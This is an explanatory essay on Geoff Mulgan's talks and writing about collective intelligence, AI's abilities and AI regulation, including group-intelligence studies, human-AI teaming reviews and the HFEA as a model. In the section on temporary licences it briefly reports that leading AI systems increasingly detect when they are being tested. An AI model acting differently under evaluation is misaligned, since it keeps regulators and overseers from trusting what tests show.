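# Geoff Mulgan's talks and interviews on "Big Mind" and AI

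## What did Mulgan mean by a "big mind", and how did he explain it to the public?

Geoff Mulgan is a British policy adviser and author. He worked in Tony Blair's government between 1997 and 2004, where his roles included head of policy in the Prime Minister's office and director of the Strategy Unit, the government's in-house planning team. He ran Nesta, a British foundation that funds and tests innovations, from 2011 to 2019, and is now Professor of Collective Intelligence, Public Policy and Social Innovation at University College London. OECD's *Geoff Mulgan*, a 2026 biography, also lists a doctorate in telecommunications, several organisations he founded or co-founded, and a knighthood in 2020.

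Princeton University Press published Mulgan's book *Big Mind: How Collective Intelligence Can Change Our World* in October 2017. The book is about "how thought happens at a large scale", among many people and often many machines, according to a publisher's interview reproduced in Zeringue (2018), *Geoff Mulgan*. An organisation gets a "bigger mind" when it draws on brains and computers beyond those it already uses, and Mulgan claims that every organisation would work better with one. Nesta's *Big Mind*, a page introducing the book, asks why smart technologies do not automatically lead to smart results. Mulgan's answer is that somebody has to organise the thinking. In *Collective intelligence as a change agent*, a post for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, he warned that crowds are "all too capable of being foolish, prejudiced and malign". He did not present the idea as new. His older examples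 include the Oxford English Dictionary, which had tens of thousands of volunteers, and the Apollo programme, which at its peak employed more than 500,000 people across more than 20,000 organisations.

### The talks and what survives of them

Mulgan was explaining the idea in public before the book appeared. *Can we be collectively intelligent about collective intelligence?* (2017) is the University of Cambridge's listing for a lecture he gave at Jesus College on 6 June that year. The fullest written account is *Dr S T Lee Public Policy Lecture 2017* (2017), a summary by the university's Centre for Science and Policy (CSaP) that links to the recording. Parts of the summary are in the future tense, so it probably began as an advance notice and is better evidence of what Mulgan planned to argue than of what he said.

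Nesta posted a live stream of the book's launch on 7 December 2017, with a short description. The RSA, a London society that runs public lectures, released audio of a talk, dated 14 December 2017. *Podcast appearances and mentions of Geoff Mulgan*, on the podcast directory Ivy.fm, has the same description but gives the date as 11 January 2018. Both entries link to an RSA event page from January 2018, which slightly favours the later date. The organisers described better collective thinking as the first priority, because there is little prospect of solving the problems of climate, health, prosperity or war without it.

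In 2018 Mulgan spoke about three kinds of thinking at FutureFest, Nesta's festival, and appeared at Hay Festival with Anthony Seldon, then Vice-Chancellor of the University of Buckingham. The written record from Hay is a programme note about the two men's books. He then appeared on the podcasts Displaced (July 2018), the OECD's (March 2019), New Constellations (2021) and Frontiers (May 2024), which all have show notes. The notes for the OECD episode, *Seven billion heads are better than one*, mention the crowdsourcing behind Wikipedia and Google Maps and a coming revolution in healthcare, but don't explain how the two are connected. The record of a December 2025 talk on new public institutions is a set of slides, which Mulgan (2026) supplied for a British government blog. His own words are easiest to find in print, in an interview from Milan, a few short essays and the transcript of a long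 conversation in January 2024.

### Assemblies and loops

Mulgan gave the plainest version of his theory in the Milan interview, *Geoff Mulgan*, which the staffing company Adecco Group published in 2018 after he had presented the book in the city. He said that a group's wisdom can go well beyond an individual's, and that the examples that work are usually hybrids of people and machines, which he called assemblies. His first example was Google Maps, which combines human brains and computers with elements from various organisations. He did not list the elements, but they include surveyed maps, satellite images, the positions of drivers' phones and corrections sent in by users. None of these is enough on its own to guide a driver. Software combines them to suggest a route, and each driver who follows it adds a new position to the data.

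He then cited Wikipedia, Duolingo (a language-teaching company that drew on thousands of volunteers), MetaSUB, which maps the microbes of cities to study antimicrobial resistance, and AIME, a network that uses AI to predict outbreaks of Zika and dengue. These projects work differently, since Wikipedia consists mostly of people writing and AIME mostly of observation and computing. They belong in the same category because of the functions they combine. In *How can whole systems think*, Mulgan wanted to connect observation, analysis, prediction, memory, creativity and judgement, whoever or whatever does each job. Google Maps is an easy case by that standard, because it observes and predicts while the driver supplies the judgement. One company also runs the service and has its own reasons to pay for it.

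Mulgan's "three loops" describe how such a system learns. He mentioned them only briefly in Milan, but an excerpt from the book in MIT Sloan Management Review (2018) defines them. In the first loop, a group thinks about a problem using the ideas it already has. In the second, it revises the categories it uses to sort the world, and in the third, it changes how it thinks. Mulgan says that the more a group does all of this, the more intelligent it is in the long run. He says groups can do it by making explicit predictions, working out why when one fails, and putting the lesson where everyone can use it.

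The loops belong to reflection, one of five conditions he sets for collective intelligence. A group should have autonomy, meaning that arguments can develop free of ego, rank and ownership. It should balance its abilities to suit the task, since plenty of groups have a lot of data but poor judgement. It should also focus on what matters, reflect on its own thinking, and bring different ways of thinking together in a decision. In this short form, the list is close to a truism. The excerpt is more useful on the difficulties each condition creates. Autonomy threatens people whose position depends on others not noticing certain things, and it can conflict with accountability. Reflection takes time, and events create pressure to act. Curiosity makes it hard to focus, particularly for clever people. So an institution that fails to meet one of these conditions may have a reason, and telling it to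 think harder won't remove that reason.

### A city's air

Mulgan used air pollution as an example of what an assembly could do for a government. Many places already have the raw material, including city sensors, readings that residents can collect, and data on traffic and building emissions. But in *To Tackle the World’s Biggest Challenges, We Need This*, an interview with the Canadian outlet Future of Good, he complained that these sensor systems, often quite good, are "completely detached from traffic planning or building management or citizen behaviour". The office that measures the air doesn't control the causes of pollution, because another office plans the roads, owners run the boilers, and residents decide whether to drive.

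In *The city as collective intelligence*, an essay for a series by advisers to the mayor of Seoul, Mulgan described the joined-up version step by step. The city first pools its own readings with those of its citizens to see where particulates gather. It then trains AI tools on the data to predict changes, for example when the weather shifts. Next, citizens and experts consider which roads are worst, which buildings emit most, and which changes would have the largest effect. Finally, the city publishes its results so that anyone can see what is working. A traffic planner would then get a forecast before a day of bad pollution, and later find out whether closing a road made any difference.

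He did not apply the three loops to this example, but one could. In the first loop, a city might reroute lorries after a bad reading. In the second, it might change its categories after finding that much of the smoke it had blamed on traffic in a given street comes from heating. In the third, it might change how it thinks by bringing in residents and doctors, after noticing that its winter forecasts keep failing because only engineers discuss them.

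Mulgan was describing a design, and he named no city that had completed the chain. The Cambridge summary says that assemblies were appearing only "in a faltering way" and that they lacked good theories of how they should work, people with the skills to build them, and a viable economic base. The comparison with Google Maps fails on the last point, because no company makes its money by connecting a city's traffic office and its sensors.

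A rival explanation for dirty air is that cities know enough to act but are unwilling to accept the consequences. Nesta's *Harnessing the digital revolution to tackle air pollution* noted that London had exceeded its annual legal limit before the end of January. Mulgan would say that this measurement was not connected to decisions. A sceptic would say that drivers and landlords vote, and that a better forecast does not change who bears the burden of a ban. Both can be true, and Mulgan's example does not distinguish between them. Eichler (2022) reported on a later project by Umbrellium, one of the organisations with a grant from Nesta's Centre for Collective Intelligence Design, which tried to give residents a sense that they could do something about air quality. The pollution is invisible, and so is anything people do about it, so the difficulty was more one of motivation than of data.

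### Clever people, stupid systems

In Milan, the interviewer asked Mulgan to name the big paradox of 2018. He answered that the world was filling up with extraordinarily smart technology but was still full of collective stupidity. He said intelligent people and sophisticated machines often work inside systems that act much more stupidly than they do. His examples were investment banks that lose billions and intelligence agencies that misjudge events abroad, and he borrowed Martin Luther King's phrase about "guided missiles but misguided men". The phrase also appears in the Seoul essay and the Sitra post, surrounded by much the same sentences, so this was evidently a prepared passage that he reused.

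The book's explanation makes this less of a paradox. Mulgan writes that the most common failure is a loss of autonomy, which happens when power overrides truth, when incentives reward the wrong thing (finance is his example) or when people are too loyal. A trader who takes a risk that ruins the bank may be acting sensibly in pursuit of a bonus. The bank looks stupid only when judged by a goal that the trader does not share. "Collective stupidity" therefore covers both groups that fail to work out what would serve them and groups whose members want different things. Better tools for thinking mainly help the first kind.

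In the Milan interview, Mulgan also named enemies: fake news, trolls, misinformation, cyber attacks, spam, prejudice and stereotypes. He expected people to spend much of the coming years building systems and institutions to fight them. Most of these are abuses, in which somebody attacks or pollutes a channel that would otherwise work.

By 2024 Mulgan traced the problem to the internet's business models instead. In *Quand la science rencontre le pouvoir, avec Geoff Mulgan* (2024), a long Carnegie Council interview with a transcript of his answers in English, he recalled a book of his from the mid-1990s about a connected world. He said he had "greatly underestimated many of the pathologies of the internet" and had probably been too optimistic. The remark was about that book and did not retract *Big Mind*, but his explanation of what went wrong is relevant to both. He said these business models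 have played on people's biases and compulsions, and that hardly any of the people who created the internet and the web foresaw that platforms would encourage compulsive behaviour or amplify lies. The unintended result was machinery that often amplified collective stupidity more than collective wisdom.

On this account, the harm comes from the ordinary running of the platforms, so it would remain even if a city or a newspaper defeated every troll. This also makes some of the 2018 examples look less harmless. If how a service makes money determines its effect on people's attention, an assembly needs the right owner and source of income as well as the right parts. Mulgan doesn't raise this point in the Milan interview.

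### Can anyone measure it?

Calling a city a brain may be only a figure of speech. The show notes for the 2024 Frontiers podcast, reprinted on Ivy.fm, define intelligence as "the capacity to make choices", together with functions such as memory, observation and judgement. That definition is so broad that a city council, a jury or a football club automatically counts as intelligent. For "intelligence" to be more than a metaphor here, it should refer to a quality that varies between groups and predicts how well they will do at a new task.

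Psychologists have looked for exactly that in small groups. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and factor analysis reduces the shared part of their scores to a single number, general intelligence. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a collective intelligence factor in the performance of human groups*, asked whether groups have such a number too. They randomly assigned 699 people to 40 groups of three in one study and 152 groups of two to five in another, and gave them puzzles, negotiations, moral decisions and brainstorming. Groups in the first study worked for up to five hours. A single factor accounted for 43 per cent of the variance in scores in the first study and 44 per cent in the second.

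*A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks*, a later paper on pairs, summarises the factor's correlations. The factor correlated at 0.52 with a group's play at computerised checkers and at 0.28 with its work on an architectural design, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Members' average intelligence correlated only weakly with the factor, at about 0.15. Groups did better when members read other people's emotions well and took equal turns talking. They also did better with more women, and members' skill at reading emotions fully accounted for this effect.

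Credé and Howardson (2017) made the statistical challenge in *The Structure of Group Task Performance*. They reanalysed six published samples and found that the general factor explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. They also pointed to two artefacts that could have inflated even that share. Some groups seem hardly to have tried, and low effort lowers scores on every task, which by itself makes scores on different tasks correlate. The data were also nested, meaning that observations came in clusters and were not independent. Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied in *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*.

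Two larger reviews appeared in 2021 and reached very different conclusions. In *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) combined 22 studies covering 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and found strong support for a general factor. How a group collaborated predicted the factor better than its members' skill or the group's make-up did, and Carnegie Mellon University described process as about twice as important as individual skill. In *g versus c*, Rowe, Hattie and Hester (2021) gathered 19 samples covering 1,359 groups and found that Woolley and her co-authors had reproduced the factor in every attempt, while independent teams had partly or completely failed to reproduce it in all seven of their samples.

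Rowe and colleagues also pooled the studies that tested groups on a further task. The factor correlated with performance on that task at 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.10 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 for the members' average IQ. But in the older and larger reviews of teams that they quote, average IQ correlated with group performance at 0.28, about as strongly as the factor did. About 80 per cent of the studies were too small to detect such effects reliably. An independent study from 2024, *High-performing teams*, found no significant link between collective intelligence and turn-taking, the reading of emotions or the share of women. Small groups may well differ in some general ability, but how much is unsettled. The pattern in the replications is hard to ignore, especially because Woolley and Thomas Malone, who both worked on the 2010 paper, also worked on the favourable review.

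Even on the favourable reading, the experiments do not show that the factor exists in cities. They used groups of two to six people, mostly for an hour or two, on tasks that a researcher had chosen. The factor also seems to appear as a single factor on well-structured tasks but not on ill-structured ones, and cleaning a city's air is a very ill-structured task. A real test, which none of these studies attempts, would compare many cities on air, transport and jobs to see whether those that do well on one also do well on the others.

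Mulgan's theory may not need a general factor anyway. A single score would hide the difference between an institution's strengths and weaknesses, such as plentiful data and poor judgement. *The Structure of Collective Intelligence* (Kommol, Riedl and Woolley, 2025) comes a little closer to his theory by splitting the factor into collective memory, attention and reasoning, a split that fits best in established groups. But it reports the same numbers of studies, people and groups as the 2021 review, so it looks like a new analysis of the same evidence.

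The research is most relevant to one of Mulgan's smaller complaints, that organisations ignore almost everything known about how to run effective meetings. In a meeting, a handful of people talk through a task for an hour or so, which is close to what the experimenters studied. If Riedl and colleagues are right, how those people work together predicts the result better than how clever each of them is, though this correlation does not show that changing how they work together would improve the result.

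## What did he say AI can and cannot do?

At FutureFest in 2018, Mulgan described three kinds of intelligence that he said are at work in the human brain all the time, according to *Future Fest*, Bonime's (2018) report for Forbes. The first is data analysis, memory and prediction. The second, which he said humans really excel at, draws on empathy, observation, intuition and strategy to create new patterns of thought. In the third, people examine the basis of their own thinking and develop wisdom and judgement. His example of something beyond AI was the idea of helping people in poverty: "That's not a premise AI could come up with yet on its own." He also said that a lot of money was going into analysis and prediction, a little into creativity and almost none into better ways of thinking. He thought this was why extremely smart companies kept doing extremely dumb things.

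These kinds of intelligence resemble the three loops of *Big Mind*. Analysis corresponds to applying existing ideas, creativity to revising categories, and self-examination to changing how one thinks. The match is loose because the loops are stages of learning, while the kinds of intelligence are abilities. A machine that could only remember and predict would still help a group revise its categories, because its failed predictions would show sooner that the old categories no longer worked.

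Six years later his view was nearly the same. The show notes for *Artificial Intelligence, Human Wisdom*, his May 2024 episode of the podcast Frontiers, describe AI as effective at observation, prediction and memory but lacking creativity, judgement and wisdom. According to the notes, people and machines together are often more effective than AI alone. The notes are a summary, and they lack the "yet" that allowed for change in the Forbes quotation. They also list observation as a strength of AI, whereas in 2018 he included it in the kind of intelligence at which humans excel. He may have used the word in different senses, since it can describe both a camera counting cars and a social worker noticing that a child is frightened. The CSaP summary of his 2017 lecture had already described rapid advances in the power to observe through AI, sensors and other devices.

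### Cleverness and wisdom

In a January 2024 interview for Carnegie Council, Anja Kaspersen asked Mulgan whether he distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. He answered that wisdom is more than accumulated cleverness, though many people imagine a continuum from data through knowledge to wisdom. He said civilisations have usually expected wisdom to include an ethical dimension, the ability to combine many ways of thinking, and close attention to the human, historical and cultural context, and that algorithms are very bad at all of this. In his view, the world has "superintelligence of certain kinds" but has made very little progress on what he called computational wisdom, and a large body of Japanese work on it "has not delivered much yet". He hoped that over the next ten or twenty years some of the effort going into large language models would turn to whether they make people wiser.

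Later in the conversation he raised "a great dilemma of the years ahead", whether ethics can become something like an algorithm. He said many people in AI think of ethics as a set of principles that a computer could use to produce the ethical answer. In his own experience, ethics was fuzzier, more ambiguous and more dependent on context. He had said earlier that ethics comes alive in difficult cases, where the right thing to do is not obvious and people have to reason it out with others. He also thought many questions people call ethical are really political. He took the distinction from Aristotle, whom he read as saying that ethics is mainly about how an individual should live and politics is about what a community decides is right for itself. How much risk to accept from nuclear power, for example, is a political question.

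His article *AI, AGI and the future* discusses what intelligence is. The Living Library, a digest of writing on governance, carries a long undated excerpt, though its mention of teams that use several AI agents suggests 2025 or later. Mulgan traces the word "intelligence" to the Latin for choosing between things, and concludes that intelligence is the ability to choose between options and has little to do with processing speed. He argues that a choice is good or bad only in relation to a purpose and an environment, so intelligence "doesn't float freely". His example is the autonomous vehicle, which combines several tools for sensing, navigating and deciding, and often needs adjusting for a new environment. He expects people and AI to shape each other as species do in a forest, with predators, diseases and periodic fires.

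The etymology doesn't prove Mulgan's claim that intelligence is fitted to its environment. The claim is still substantive, and the evidence on it is mixed. If intelligence always fitted a niche, a tool made for everyone should do badly at specialist work, yet ChatGPT, a general-purpose consumer product, has solved a problem in research mathematics. Mulgan softens his claim considerably by allowing that some of the tools may be generic.

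In the article, he also complains that people squeeze AI into "anachronistic categories" by asking whether it is conscious, self-aware or creative, and he suspects that few such categories will prove adequate. This undercuts his earlier claim that AI lacks creativity.

### Creativity

If creativity means finding an idea that experts had missed, AI now has it, and the clearest examples are in mathematics. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published a five-page paper that lists Claude as its author and settles the invariant subspace problem. In a space with finitely many dimensions, every complex linear transformation maps at least one line into itself. Such a line is an invariant subspace, and mathematicians use these subspaces to break a transformation into simpler pieces. Hilbert spaces have lengths and angles but can have infinitely many dimensions. The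 open question was whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space has a closed invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space.

Claude proved that the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no by constructing an operator without an invariant subspace. The Spanish blog post *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, 2026) explains the proof. The operator is the limit of a sequence built from operators on larger and larger finite-dimensional spaces, each of which gives zero when applied enough times. The proof assumes that the limit has an invariant subspace and derives a contradiction. Not everybody expected this result, since specialists had twice announced the opposite answer. Eva Gallardo and Carl Cowen did so in 2013 but withdrew their paper after a gap was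 found, and Per Enflo posted a paper in 2023 that also answered yes.

On 5 November, while working on the problem, Claude read a construction from an October result by OpenAI on hyperinvariant subspaces, which every operator that commutes with the original one must also preserve. This was a weaker result, because an operator without hyperinvariant subspaces can still have invariant ones. OpenAI's construction separated its blocks using projections that commute with the operator. The range of any such projection is itself an invariant subspace, so the same method could not have solved the harder problem. Claude instead coupled copies of a single block through small perturbations, and had the proof by 14 November. Human mathematicians do much of their work this way, taking a method from a related problem, seeing why it falls short and replacing the part that fails.

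A sceptic could still call this a limited sort of creativity. In August 2026, *No, AI Doesn’t Mean the End of Mathematics*, on Schneier on Security, sorted AI's results into counterexamples to statements that people had been trying to prove and new applications of known techniques. The invariant subspace result fits that description quite well. The Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939 that an AI model resolved in July, perhaps does too. Fortune (2026) reported that the Jacobian result had been verified by the next morning. At least one other result fits less well. Nature described how Liam Price, who has no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve problem 1196 on Paul Erdős's list, with a strategy that surprised specialists.

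The claim in the Frontiers notes that AI lacks creativity is therefore wrong as of late 2026. The Forbes quotation is harder to dismiss because it concerned premises, meaning the choice of what to work on, and people posed all of these mathematical problems. The nearest thing to an exception is in Anthropic (2026). In August a staff member asked Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but made unexpected progress on a related question, raising the proven minimum share of the zeta function's zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Claude came upon that question itself, though it was close to the one it had been given.

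In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician Bessis writes that the hard part of one of his theorems was sensing that something like it should exist and finding a framework in which it was easy to express. Once he had the right definitions, the rest mostly followed. This is close to Mulgan's second loop, and it would support his case better than his poverty example does. A language model asked what a government should work on will readily suggest helping the poor, because the idea is common in its training text. That answer isn't creative, but it wouldn't be creative from a minister either. The example therefore depends on the words "on its own", which have more to do with whether a machine has aims than with how well it thinks.

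Anyone who says what AI cannot do risks moving the line each time a machine crosses it. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* quotes mathematician Jordan Ellenberg, who predicted in 2014 that if machines took over much of today's research, "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'" Mulgan avoids this problem by later doubting the category of creativity, but that doubt also means he can no longer use creativity to define what people are for.

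The journalist Jordana Cepelewicz gives a different answer, which Alonso (2026) summarises in *Reseña de «Is AI the end of math as we know it?»*: AI gives correct but opaque results, while mathematicians value understanding above all, so their work shifts towards interpreting what machines find. The invariant subspace proof needed some of this work. Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument and helped to improve the writing. Proof-checking software verified every step of a formal version, but such software does not establish that the formal statement matches the question mathematicians meant to ask. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) unfolded the definitions one by one and confirmed that it does.

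### People and machines together

Mulgan's claim that combinations of people and AI often beat AI alone is the easiest of the three to test. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) gathered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, with 370 measured effects. Each experiment recorded how people did alone, how the AI did alone and how they did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23 (95 per cent interval from 0.07 to 0.39).

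This is a stricter test than Mulgan's claim needs, because he compared the combination only with AI. The results are more useful when separated by whether people or the AI did better alone. When people did better, the combination beat both by 0.46, but when the AI did better, adding people made the result worse than the AI's own by 0.54. One study in the sample found both effects using the same design. In sorting pictures of birds, the AI was right 73 per cent of the time, people 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 55 and the two together 69. Vaccaro and colleagues think the likely reason is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the machine.

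So Mulgan was right about tasks on which people still outperformed AI, and such tasks become fewer every year. The kind of task may matter too. Combinations of people and AI showed a loss (0.27) when people had to choose between fixed options and seemed to show a gain (0.19) when they had to create something, though the second estimate rests on only 34 effects and could easily be zero.

*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) notes that most of these experiments used older classifiers and predate frontier language models. That was a good reason to doubt the result until October 2026, when Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, published a second review limited to generative AI. Their AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 effects from 420 papers. People working with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 comparisons that also measured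 the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI by 0.35 standard deviations. Hardly any study appears in both reviews, so older systems don't explain the pattern.

The new review's agents may have misread studies, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage. The review also included only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to appear, so many of the AI systems it covers must be weaker than those in use now. If the pattern from 2024 holds and people add least where the AI is strongest, the review probably overstates how well people and AI perform together. Thomas Malone, who also worked on the 2010 study of group intelligence, is an author of both reviews, but this finding is not what a researcher in collective intelligence would hope for.

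A second opinion can make a forecast worse. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) shows that the result depends on accuracy and, to a large extent, on whether the person and the model make the same mistakes. For example, suppose that neither forecaster is biased and that the person's typical error is twice the machine's. A plain average of their forecasts then beats the machine only if the correlation between their errors is below −0.25, meaning that they tend to err in opposite directions. With ideal weights, which nobody knows in advance, giving the person's forecast some weight helps as long as the correlation is below 0.5. On real forecasting benchmarks, current models did not naturally meet the paper's conditions, and prompts that asked for different errors had little effect. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) suggests that errors might coincide in research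 because people and machines rely on the same literature, datasets and conventional assumptions.

Mulgan gave a decent reply to all this before the evidence came in. In an assembly, each job goes to whoever does it best, so a driver using Google Maps does not have to check the satellite images. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Only three experiments split the task beforehand, and they showed a small gain that could be due to chance. In the 2026 review, combinations with some division of labour did better, relative to the stronger partner alone, than those without it (p = 0.031). That comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways. Still, the evidence favours Mulgan's assemblies more than the general idea that a person plus a machine beats a machine alone.

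ABC News' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) concerns a mathematician who worked with Claude. Individual successes like this do not help much here because, without a comparison group, one cannot tell how far the mathematician or Claude would have got alone.

### What could show that a machine is wise?

Mulgan claims that AI systems lack wisdom. He also argues that AI has not made people or institutions wiser, a separate claim that needs different evidence. He makes this second claim in a draft paper introduced on the site Mindhive as *A Loop Theory of Wisdom*, where he asks whether an organisation or a society can become wiser and says that rapid progress with data and AI has not led to obviously wiser action.

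His definition makes the first claim at least partly testable. To test attention to context, one could give experienced officials and an AI system the same hard case, such as whether to close a village school, and then change a detail that ought to matter, such as whether the last bus from the next nearest school leaves before lessons end. A wise adviser should respond to that change but ignore a change in the village's name. To test whether the adviser integrates several ways of thinking, one could ask a teacher, an economist and a parent to judge the answers without knowing who wrote them. It would support Mulgan if AI systems gave much the same advice whatever the circumstances, and count against him if the judges regularly preferred the AI's answers.

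The ethical part is harder, since judges would reward answers that agree with their own values. Context has no natural limit, so a defender of human wisdom could always name another circumstance that the machine had missed. Someone would have to set the standard before seeing the results. Mulgan did not propose one in the Carnegie interview, where his only evidence was the disappointing Japanese research. But he spoke of what had not been delivered "yet" and what might happen within twenty years, so he treated machine wisdom as possible.

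One could test the second claim by comparing organisations that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, over several years, on decisions whose results people can later assess. We can learn little from the observation that action is not "obviously" wiser today, because nobody knows how wise it would have been without AI. A failure of institutions would not show that the machines lack wisdom either, because a government can receive excellent advice and ignore it, as we would expect from Mulgan's account of clever people in stupid systems.

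Mulgan doubts that ethics can be an algorithm, for two reasons. The first, that ethics depends on context, is a good objection to a list of rules in a computer but a weaker one to large language models, which are also algorithms but learn from vast amounts of text and change their answers with the details of a case. His second argument, about responsibility, is stronger. He wants leaders who can explain how they weighed data, ethics and politics, and whom the public can hold to account. This is a reason to leave a decision with a person even if a machine would give a better answer, so measuring what AI can do won't refute it.

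In *AI, AGI and the future*, Mulgan goes further and writes that "there is no conceivable calculus" that could capture what wasps, bears, humans and machines want, or make their wishes commensurable. In his words, "Money is commensurable. Value is not." Health services do put a price on an extra year of life, but he could answer that the price results from a political decision and does not replace one. His position is philosophical, so better machines are not evidence against it. He then writes, "Machines can be aligned. Sentient beings cannot be." This claim is less secure, because applying it requires knowing whether a given machine is sentient, and Mulgan has just dismissed the question of whether AI is conscious as an anachronism.

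## What institutions did he say AI needs?

In his Cambridge lecture of June 2017, Mulgan proposed a "machine intelligence commission" that would study where the technology was heading, reduce its risks and involve the public. According to CSaP's summary, he warned that without such a body, crises and scandals would probably become a major barrier to progress. He had first made the proposal in a talk to the Alan Turing Institute in February 2016. Mulgan's *A machine intelligence commission for the UK* calls for institutions that could "interrogate, inspect and influence" new technology. These powers go further than giving advice, because an inspector can check what a company's algorithm does without relying on the company's account.

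He argued that distrust had held back genetically modified crops and the use of personal health data, while the history of human fertilisation showed how a new field could earn trust and grow. At FutureFest in 2018 he added nuclear power to his examples of failure. Nesta released a YouGov poll that week in which 41 per cent of British adults called AI at least as great a threat to mankind as nuclear weapons.

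Distrust has not been the barrier Mulgan expected. More than a billion people now use conversational AI every week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). People evidently use a technology that worries them, at least when it is cheap and can be launched without their consent. His warning may be more accurate for public services that depend on sharing patients' records. In the lecture, he also called it "wholly wrong" to describe data as the new oil, and doubted that the ways of organising data that people had stumbled into would stay legitimate.

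Nesta claimed in 2018 that the government was creating Mulgan's commission as the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The Sunak government later renamed the centre, and the official notice, *The CDEI is now the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit*, described its role as developing tools and techniques for responsible adoption. In January 2025 the technology ministry split the unit's work between three of its own teams, according to the unit's *Continuing to drive responsible adoption of technology* (2025). The government abolished the ministry in July 2026, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *DSIT scrapped and new AI minister appointed*. Nothing in the official notices suggests that the centre could inspect a company's algorithms. Britain therefore never tried the commission Mulgan had described, so the centre's fate is poor evidence about whether one would work.

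### The fertility regulator

The institution Mulgan most wanted to copy for AI was the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which regulates fertility treatment and embryo research in the UK. He praised it in the January 2024 Carnegie Council interview and again in a webinar that survives as edited highlights in Jericho Chambers' *An Uneasy Interdependence*.

In his account, the country first had a huge public argument about in vitro fertilisation and cloning, and Parliament debated the subject at greater length than any scientific question since. It then created a powerful regulator, which decided what clinics and researchers could do and had a duty to explain its reasoning to the public as it went along. Mulgan said this allowed constant experiment while keeping public confidence, whereas some other countries simply banned stem cell research. He gave no figures for public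 confidence.

The philosopher Mary Warnock's committee reported in 1984, and Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in 1990. Politicians first set hard limits on the issues people cared about most, including a ban on keeping embryos in the laboratory beyond 14 days, and then left the experts at the authority to license work within those limits.

Copying this for AI is difficult because much of the technology is outside Britain. A fertility clinic in Britain cannot lawfully treat patients without a licence. The UN panel estimates that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent. It also points out that nobody can recall a model once its developer has released it openly. A British regulator could still license the use of AI in hospitals or courts, but it would have much less control over which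 models exist.

Mulgan asked why nothing like the HFEA had appeared for the internet or AI. He mainly put it down to bad luck, because digital technology arrived just as many countries lost faith in government. He named China and India as partial exceptions. In the Jericho interview he also blamed big technology companies for scaring governments away from regulation, and politicians for not understanding enough to resist.

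### Cars and temporary licences

Mulgan thought AI would need more than one regulator. He compared it to the car, which arrived in the nineteenth century and gradually acquired speed limits, road markings, driving tests, drink-driving laws and emission standards. Speed bumps came later, often out of concern for children, and most recently campaigners have tried to stop drivers idling their engines outside schools. He expected AI to end up with just as many laws and norms, under several institutions, and did not think a single idea of safety could cover them all. He criticised Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, for treating safety as the only issue that mattered.

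The comparison with cars is a good guide to the eventual number of rules for AI. The UN panel already counts more than 40 types of instrument for governing AI, though it calls them fragmented and finds that they rarely measure real-world effects. The comparison is less useful for timing, because many of the rules for cars followed years of deaths, and a society that did the same with AI would wait for harm before making rules.

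Mulgan also accused AI scientists of doing "an amazing but very unhealthy job" of blocking debate about such details, but he named nobody and gave no example. The charge is too broad, since Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI scientists, now co-chairs the UN panel and has been calling for governments to act. Mulgan may have meant that arguments about catastrophe crowd out arguments about schools and jobs, which would fit his complaint about Sunak, but he did not say so.

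Mulgan proposed anticipatory regulation as a way to act earlier. The model that became dominant in the 1990s gave companies certainty through a few simple principles that governments might revise every 20 years. He thought this model didn't suit products that nobody can foresee two years ahead. Under his proposal, the law sets the outcomes and gives the regulator latitude over the rules. The regulator grants a temporary licence with conditions, collects data on what happens, and reviews the licence after, say, a year. It can also try things out with companies in simulations or test beds.

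Suppose a company wants to sell software that decides which patients a hospital sees first. A regulator might license it for use in five hospitals for a year, if nurses can overrule it and the hospitals report every serious delay. The regulator would then compare their records with those of similar hospitals before extending, changing or ending the licence.

A year may be too long for a licence. The UN panel cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, the length would grow three- to eightfold in a year, and the regulator could be reviewing a very different product from the one it licensed. Testing is also getting harder, because leading systems increasingly detect when they are being tested. Temporary permission shifts risk onto companies, and the largest can bear it most easily.

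Mulgan welcomed the EU AI Act, though he thought it should have come ten years earlier. Large language models had emerged while legislators were still debating it and had cast doubt on some of its principles. He expected the Act to be hard to implement, and said it would need strong regulators with freedom to choose their rules, which might take a few more years.

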